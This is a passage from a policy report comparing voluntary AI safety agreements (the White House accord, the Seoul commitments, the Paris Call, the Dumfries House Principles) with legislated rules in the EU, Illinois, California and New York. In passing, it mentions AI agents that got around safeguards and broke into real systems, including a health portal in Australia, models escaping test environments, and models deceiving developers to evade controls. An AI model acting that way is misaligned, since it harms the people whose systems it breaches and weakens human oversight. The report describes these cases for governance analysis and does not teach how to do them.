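The change in attitude is probably the strongest argument for defending the accord as a first step. Once Trump has signed a text in favour of outside audits, Republicans in Congress can vote for an audit law without seeming to defy him, though they would have to want one. NDTV Profit reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, which is not a promise to legislate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the accord "a recipe for disaster", according to *Incumbent Advantage*.

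### The six questions

Sixteen companies eventually joined the Biden administration's pledges, and six signed the accord with Trump. In both cases the White House published the text but no record of the negotiations. For instance, Amodei had a private dinner with Trump two days before the signing, and the public does not know whether they discussed the wording.

Neither president needed special legal authority, because companies can make promises without a statute. A president's signature doesn't make a company's promise law, although Trump told reporters that he had signed "as president" and compared the accord to a constitution. Congress did not vote on either document.

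No agency has the specific job of enforcing the pledges. The FTC could pursue a company that deceives the public about its conduct, and the White House can also apply pressure. Inside each company, the directors responsible for enforcing the accord owe their main duties to the company.

The people whose systems the agents broke into had the most obvious claim to be heard in 2026, but the accord does not even give them the right to be notified. Smaller developers also did not sign the accord, though it could become the basis for rules they must follow, and unlike Microsoft and Amazon, they had no one at the lunch.

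## From the Seoul commitments to the Paris Call

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies each promised to publish a plan for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The White House accord had no such deadline. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments, companies and civil society groups signed on 9 November 2026, is broader than the Seoul promise, but the French presidency announced no timetable for it.

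### The Seoul commitments

Britain started a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea. One purpose of the series was to give leading companies somewhere to present and improve their own safety frameworks, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence research institute.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, each company promised to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, explain how it would test whether a model was approaching them, and describe its safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. But because the companies chose their own thresholds, even a reckless developer could keep the promise by setting them high.

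Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more had joined by the Paris summit. METR listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline for publishing them.

| Country | Framework on METR's list | No framework on the list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
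| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

Twelve frameworks from 20 companies is a mediocre result, and xAI's was only a draft. The deadline didn't prompt all twelve, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. It probably sped up some of the others, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025.

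The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, but anyone could check which companies had published a framework. The commitments also came up at the Paris summit, in a series of talks on trust in AI mentioned in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

By September 2026, some governments wanted more than company frameworks. During the UN General Assembly, 20 countries said in a statement that AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They suggested that UN members explore creating an international institution to set standards and help verify compliance (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Trump rejected any such scheme in his speech the same day.

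Seven weeks later, President Macron chaired a follow-up meeting to the Évian lunch, with about 50 people attending in Paris or by video. It ended with the Paris Call. The table draws on a detailed summary of the French presidency's communiqué in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

| Subject | Who made the promise | What they promised |
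|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, developers and researchers | Build a common framework for assessing and managing risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Publication | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository |
| Incident warnings | All signatories | Improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents; study a new mechanism for international cooperation |
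| Whistleblowers | Governments | Provide secure, confidential channels for people to report systemic risks |
| Shutdown | Developers | Set up ways to interrupt a model's operation |
| Liability | Policymakers | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders |

Developers also promised to report their models' known risks and limits publicly, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and strengthen internal oversight.

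The evaluation framework would build on the work of a network of government testing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, launched it in 2024 under another name. Building on this work is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it also means that the signatories will depend heavily on testers from governments that did not sign the Call.

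The promise on shutdown is weaker than it may sound. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies committed to shut down their systems when things go wrong. ABC Color reports only that they committed to set up the means to do so, which leaves each company to decide when to use them. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, also release open-weight models, which they cannot switch off once users have downloaded them.

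Governments will find it easier to set up the whistleblower channels than to protect the people who use them. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, whose government did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could warn the French or Canadian government, but those countries' laws would do little to protect her from being fired.

Liability is the one subject on which ministers will probably need their legislatures to pass a law. Suppose an American company's AI agent disables a hospital's computers in Oslo. The law would have to settle whether the hospital can sue the developer or only the business using the agent, which country's courts would hear the case, and how the hospital would collect damages. The signatories want legal frameworks that give companies "certainty" and also protect citizens, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without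 ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. These aims can conflict, because a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but leave the hospital to pay for most of its own repairs.

### Who attended and who signed

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives the full list of signatories as announced by the Canadian prime minister's office:

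- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The French presidency mentioned seven companies and the Canadian list has ten, most likely because the two governments were counting different things. According to ABC Color, executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, whereas the Canadian list covers everyone who signed, so at least three companies must have signed without an executive at the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) obscures this by moving straight from the "seven participating companies" to their signature of the text. It names four of the seven: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

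More governments attended than signed.

| Government or body | At the meeting | On the list of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Head of state or government | Yes |
| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Head of state or government | No |
| United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No |
| United Nations, OECD | Representatives | No |
| China | Not on the published guest list | No |
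| EU institutions | Not on the published guest list | No |

Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but at least four of the governments at the meeting did not sign.

The Japanese government decided not to join the Call, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), although Global News names Japan among the countries that endorsed it. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that Japan was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the meeting that there were several ways to make frontier AI safe, and that Japan would urge other countries to use the Hiroshima Process effectively. Japan founded that process, which covers some of the same subjects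 as the Call, so it had its own reason to hesitate.

Britain's reasons are less clear. The UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham thanked Macron, offered UK AISI's expertise and said AI would top the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It does not mention the Paris Call. Burnham may have wanted to save any agreement for his own summit, or to avoid annoying Washington, but the readout does not directly support either explanation.

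The absence of the EU institutions is odd, because three of the six signatory states are EU members and the EU already has binding rules on frontier models. The German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, from dpa-AFX, asks in a subheading whether the initiative was bypassing the EU. If so, France was promoting voluntary commitments without the body that can enforce those rules.

BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. All four matter more to frontier AI than most of the signatories do. China had signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. Google, Meta and three Chinese developers had signed the Seoul commitments. Only five of the ten companies in the Paris Call had signed in Seoul, and some of the newcomers are far from the frontier,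 such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generators.

The list may grow, since the Call is open to new signatories. In 2018, Macron launched a similar document on cybersecurity, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, and the United States joined it three years later under a different president.

### What the public would gain

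The French presidency called the declaration the first to combine AI companies' commitments on a coordinated international response to frontier risks. That is doubtful, because 16 companies from several continents had already made commitments about the same dangers in Seoul. The declaration has a better claim to being new because governments, companies and civil society groups signed one text, with duties for each, whereas in Seoul the companies and governments had separate documents.

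The public repository is the most useful promise. Suppose testers give three models 100 attempts each to escape a sealed test environment, and they succeed 2, 5 and 30 times. The repository could show those figures side by side without explaining how any model escaped. A member of parliament could then ask a minister why the third model was on sale, and a hospital could choose one of the others. The reports under the Hiroshima Process rarely allow such comparisons.

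Whether this works will depend on who decides what counts as "sensitive". A company could describe an embarrassing result as a security risk, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. Independent testers would be better placed to decide, and the company could still object to particular details.

The incident warnings could also prevent delays like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in. A proper warning system would give each government a contact, a deadline and a form. So far, the signatories have promised to strengthen warnings, which could mean adopting all of these measures or changing very little. Australia is not a signatory, so the next warning might not reach it any faster.

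The civil society signatures deserve less weight, because signing gives the groups no power to inspect a company or make it answer questions. SaferAI helped design the Hiroshima questionnaire, and LawZero has Yoshua Bengio's scientific expertise, so the groups can tell when a company's answer is evasive. Signing also gives them some standing to complain if the other signatories break their promises. But they have put their reputations behind a declaration they cannot enforce, and critics may find it harder to attack a text with safety researchers' names on it.

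Of the four, Ifri is a French foreign policy institute and the other three mainly work on AI safety. None is a trade union, a consumer organisation or a group for people harmed by AI. They are well suited to judging whether a test for biological-weapons risk makes sense, but they have no particular mandate to speak for a nurse whose hospital has lost its records.

Some of the signatories also have financial ties. Global News reports that the Canadian government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before signing. Karadeglija adds that Canada was putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. Funding a national AI company or safety research is not improper. However, if Cohere had a bad test result, Canadian ministers would be among those responsible for publishing it and would have a financial reason to want it kept quiet.

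### What the Call lacks

Libnanews notes that the French communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. A timetable would have been easy to include. For example, the signatories could have promised to open the repository by June 2027, and the public could then have easily checked whether they had, as it could after Seoul. Sanctions are harder, because governments would need legal powers to impose them and companies might refuse to sign. But the signatories could have agreed to remove a company's name if it stopped publishing its results, which is roughly what the OECD can do under the Hiroshima Process.

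Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. The record since 2023 mostly supports him, though "failed" is a little harsh for the Seoul commitments, which did produce twelve documents that critics could examine.

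Canada is a good test of the argument that voluntary agreements lead to laws. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots. He also announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies on noise and pollution from data centres, which shows that a government can pursue both routes at once. The Paris Call would be more convincing as a first step if each of the six governments had promised to introduce a bill on incident reporting or liability by a certain date.

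No parliament had to approve the declaration before the leaders signed it. That is normal for a non-binding text, which avoids the parliamentary procedures many countries have for treaties. Governments could still have published a draft and let a committee question ministers about it. The parts on liability and whistleblowers would have benefited most, because legislators will have to write much of the law on those subjects.

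### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III, Britain's unelected head of state, led the next effort, inviting AI executives to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, in September 2026. News of the meeting leaked before it was announced, and The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* relays what two unnamed people told Politico. The expected guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI.

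The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, organised further confidential talks, according to Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain*, a translated Reuters report. It published the resulting principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) gives all ten:

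- AI is an essential driver of human progress.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense, so developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Power brings responsibility, and individuals, companies and states must all be accountable for how they use it.
- Humans must stay responsible for the gravest decisions, such as killing or convicting someone, or denying them medical care or freedom.
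- The principles apply in both the physical and the digital world.
- AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design, without manipulation or deceit.
- People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly, including its use of natural resources.
- AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
- AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

It is hard to imagine a company breaking the first of these. The fifth has more content because it bears on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. OpenAI helped develop the principles and has a Pentagon contract, so a journalist could reasonably ask whether the contract always keeps a human responsible for a decision to kill. Without access to the full contract, the public has to rely on OpenAI's answer.

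It is uncertain exactly who agreed to the principles. Kommersant's *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ*, citing the BBC, says that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft did. The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were at the launch. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* also says companies "agreed" the text, a vaguer term than "signed". Government representatives, academics and civil society organisations also helped draft the principles, but the reports do not specify which of them had a say in the final wording.

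Before the September meeting, a royal official told Politico that the King would bring people together and listen, without giving his own views. But at the meeting he asked whether the world needed adequate means of control before it was too late. Most people would probably agree with him, but British voters cannot remove a monarch, and ministers normally answer to Parliament on his behalf. Freedom of information law also exempts officials' communications with the sovereign, so the public may never learn what the palace and the government said to each other about the event.

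Earlier that week Burnham, who attended the reception, had told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and that he wanted world leaders to approve a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. This was more accountable, because the committee's members could question him about the plan and can call him back if it fails. They have no comparable way to question the King. The Ditchley Foundation, however, never claimed that its principles would replace regulation.

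### The six questions

| Question | The Paris Call | The Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Leaders of nine countries, Bessent, the UN, the OECD, AI executives, researchers and civil society groups | The King, the Ditchley Foundation, AI companies, officials, academics and civil society groups |
| What did they publish? | The declaration, but no record of the negotiations | The ten principles; the talks were confidential |
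| What legal authority existed? | None needed for a non-binding declaration | None needed |
| What did the legislature do? | No parliament had to approve it | Parliament had no role in approving it |
| Who enforces the result? | Nobody, unless governments pass laws or use existing ones | Nobody |
| Who was affected but absent? | Most of the world's governments, and people harmed by AI incidents | The public, including the workers and students the principles are meant to help |

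The six states that signed are all rich. Sierra Leone, the only African country whose leader joined the Paris meeting, did not sign.

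## Rules made through legislatures

None of the agreements between companies and governments needed a vote in a legislature, but some legislatures have written binding rules for the same developers. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California and New York enacted laws on frontier models in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Two common defences of agreements are that legislatures are too slow for AI and that big companies would capture them anyway. The experience of these legislatures is the best available test of both claims.

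### From the AI Act to a code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and its proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament added them during negotiations. Under Article 53, companies that provide such models must document them and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

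These duties are broad, and a company could reasonably ask how much testing counts as an evaluation. Article 56 therefore requires the Commission's AI Office to help draw up codes of practice that supply the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the resulting code as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that refuse have the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way.

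The drafting began with a public consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. The first draft appeared in November and drew 354 written submissions. A second followed in December. The third, in March 2025, was the last one open to comment, according to Project DisCo, a technology industry blog. The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. By comparison, the public had about a week to comment on the Hiroshima principles.

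Kroet (2025), a Euronews journalist, counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. Refusing puts a company at a modest disadvantage, because signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

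The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

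### Who had the drafters' attention

Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice in April 2025. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the text (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with privileged access. The groups relied on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, so outsiders can't check all of their evidence.

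However, the Commission's own documents support the central claim. In every drafting round, the AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Before drafting began, the Commission justified these workshops by saying that providers were the "main addressees" of the code, and it promised minutes to all participants.

That is a fair reason to ask OpenAI how long a test takes or what a filing would cost. But the minutes were a weak safeguard. The first workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to a speaker, and the European Commission promised only "high-level" minutes. A writers' group could learn from them that providers disliked a clause, but not which provider objected or what it offered instead.

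The end of the process attracted more criticism. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access just before the text became final. When the code came out, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen urged companies to sign it in terms that fit this criticism: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

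Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

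The third draft made it optional for companies to assess several kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen that month, warning of the consequences if AI models spread discrimination or illegal content, and ANSA (2025) reports that they urged her to reject a weak code if necessary. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital-industry associations called the same draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". The draft probably did move towards what the industry wanted, since the lobbyists and their opponents agree on the direction. This doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change, since the experts may have decided that those risks were hard to measure.

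Parliament had passed the Act but had no vote on the code. Its members could still use the Act to challenge the code, as Sergey Lagodinsky did. He complained to the Ombudswoman that the Act requires providers to document energy use, while the code excuses them when the data are missing (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). She opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission for clarity (Digital Policy Alert (2026), in *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). No member of Congress could make the same complaint about the White House accord, because there is no statute to compare it with.

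### How Illinois passed its law

In early 2026, Illinois legislators had competing ideas about frontier AI. On 3 February, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The bill would also have set up a consortium to develop ILCompute, a public cloud computing service.

A day later Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which OpenAI later supported. It would have protected developers from liability when a model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill, SB 3261. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil called the liability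 shield "pretty indefensible" because a company would get near-total protection in return for publishing a plan that nobody could enforce.

The bill that passed, SB 315, started in January 2025 as a change to the state's law on predatory loans. On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with a new AI law (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Using an old bill saves time because it has already passed its early stages. But anyone searching for AI bills in April would have had no reason to look at this one.

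The Senate's executive committee heard the new text on 13 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the bill. The main dispute was over annual outside audits, which went further than California's law. The Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an expensive burden on firms with few lawyers or none (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens Kudon's objection, although he argued that AI's growth would soon make that a low threshold.

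Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May. Schweikert says they responded to the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who prompted which change. The amendments set out who could act as an auditor and what an audit must cover, and added annual disclosure statements and fees for large developers. They also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. The changes strengthened the bill in some ways and made it easier on the companies in others.

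| Date in 2026 | What happened to SB 315 |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Edly-Allen files the amendment that turns it into an AI bill |
| 13 May | Senate committee backs the amendment, 13–0 |
| 20 May | Same committee backs a second amendment, 13–0 |
| 21 May | Edly-Allen files a fourth amendment; the Senate adopts all four and passes the bill, 52–5 |
| 25 May | House votes 66–29 to suspend a procedural rule |
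| 26 May | House committee approves the bill, 12–0 |
| 27 May | House passes the bill, 110–0 |
| 6 July | Governor JB Pritzker signs it |

The dates up to 27 May come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a bill tracker. The bill moved too fast in its final stages for good scrutiny. Senators adopted the fourth amendment on the day Edly-Allen filed it, and the House spent six days on the whole bill. But anyone can still read each version and see how every legislator voted. Cunningham, who had sponsored the liability shield, became a sponsor of SB 315, which doesn't include one.

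### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

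Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it. The accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors but includes none of these conditions.

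Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, points out that the auditor checks whether a company keeps to its own safety framework, so a company could follow a poor framework faithfully, pass the audit and release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, an industry group, worried that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

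The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million, 200 times the $3 million maximum.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The only other case it covers is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly broke into a health portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, might well fall outside the definition.

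### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

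New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and closely resembled California's law.

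The three states' laws now share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Latham & Watkins (2026) find no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit in the other two. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would struggle to avoid all of them.

### Attempts to override the states

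In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed SB 315 five months later.

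Congress has the right to replace state laws with a national one, and members would have to vote for it in public. But if it overrode the states without passing its own rules, the voluntary agreements would be almost the only American rules left for frontier safety. The executive order is harder to defend democratically, because it pressures elected state legislatures after the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws.

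In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called federal legislation unlikely in the near term. Neither the bill on CAISI's role nor the one on outside evaluators had become law when Trump and the six executives signed their accord that September.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published between the Illinois vote and the signing, argues that society should manage frontier risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". It proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on the three state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

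Under the proposal, Congress would write the review procedure, but OpenAI would still decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. However, OpenAI would have to publish the findings and explain its response, which is considerably more than the public gets from CAISI's current agreements.

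OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", though less than two months earlier it had been backing the Illinois shield. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have seen that the shield was unpopular. Its earlier position was on the record, so legislators could compare the two.

### How slow are legislatures?

The table shows the time from when a rule was first proposed to when its first duties take effect. For the agreements, the time starts when leaders ordered the work or companies made the promise.

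| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | First duties or reports | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026, as SB 3312 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 11 |
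| Hiroshima Process reporting | May 2023 | October 2023 | February 2025 | 21 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took more than four years from the original proposal to apply, and five before the Commission could enforce them. This count somewhat overstates the delay, because the original proposal contained no such rules. California's count also depends on the starting point. The state took 23 months if counted from SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Illinois's audits will also start 23 months after Edly-Allen's first bill.

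Even on those counts, the American states were about as quick as the Hiroshima Process. Legislatures seem slow mainly compared with pledges that companies can make very quickly, but a pledge without a deadline may take much longer to have any effect.

The need for speed in an emergency does not justify leaving general rules on testing and audits to private negotiation for three years, even though no legislature could have acted as fast as the Commerce Department did in June. The EU's method also addresses the worry that technical rules go out of date, because legislators set the duties and experts can revise the code without amending the Act.

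### What lobbying changed

Industry capture is a stronger objection to legislatures than slowness. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. The fines in New York's bill fell by 90% between the vote and the final law, and audit requirements failed twice in California. Schweikert adds that industry lobbyists had urged states to adopt a common standard, so the largest developers can tolerate the template that all three jurisdictions share.

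Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, and other legislators could easily take the committee's choice as a warning.

Companies also lost some of these fights. Start-up groups and TechNet failed to remove the Illinois audits, and OpenAI did not get the liability shield it wanted. Legislatures have to listen to rival interests, so a competitor may oppose a favour that one company asks for. The SAFA plan has no stage at which rival interests must be heard.

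Evidence of lobbying is also much easier to find in legislation. A New Yorker can compare the bill that passed in June 2025 with the amended law and ask Hochul why the ban disappeared. Nobody outside the negotiations can do that with the White House accord, because no earlier draft is public. Hochul's talks over the amendments were also largely private, as were the EU's workshops, but the results had to be published as text that elected members could reject.

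### The six questions

| Question | The EU's Act and code | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Parliament and member states on the Act; experts and about 1,000 participants on the code, with extra workshops for providers | Both chambers, the governor, state officials, developers, start-up groups and non-profits |
| What did they publish? | Every draft of the code, but only broad minutes of the workshops | The bill, its amendments and the votes |
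| What legal authority existed? | The AI Act | The state's power to make law |
| What did the legislature do? | Passed the Act, but did not vote on the code | Wrote, amended and passed the law |
| Who enforces the result? | The Commission | The attorney general |
| Who was affected but absent? | Users outside the EU | Users outside Illinois |

These rules differ sharply from the agreements in authority, legislative involvement and enforcement. A company can ignore the Paris Call without breaking any law, but the Commission can fine Meta whether or not it signed the code. The public record is also fuller, particularly in Illinois, where a voter can find out how each senator voted.

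The participants differ less, since OpenAI and Anthropic were influential in Springfield and Brussels as well as at Évian. But in the two legislatures, start-ups, campaign groups and opposition politicians could argue with them. People in other countries still have no vote, and can only hope that developers apply the same precautions everywhere.

People in Illinois also have limited rights under the Act. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, but victims cannot sue under the Act, and it exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029, the emergency agency must send legislators an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

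## What transparency would require

Even a legislature working in public can allow some secrecy, as Illinois did for incident reports. Agreements between companies and governments need similar rules about what can stay secret, and existing law already provides some of them.

### What the public would need to know

Governments often announce these agreements in a press release that names the companies and describes the aims, but an outsider would need much more information to check how an agreement works.

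| What to publish | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| The parties, including any that join later | See who made the promises and who stayed out |
| The full text, with annexes and side letters | Check whether the press release left anything out |
| Start and end dates | Raise objections before the parties renew |
| What each side must do | Notice when one of them stops doing it |
| Money, computing power, staff and access that change hands | Look for conflicts of interest |
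| Meetings, with dates, names and subjects | Ask who proposed a clause |
| Results, such as which models officials tested and how the company responded | Judge whether the agreement works |
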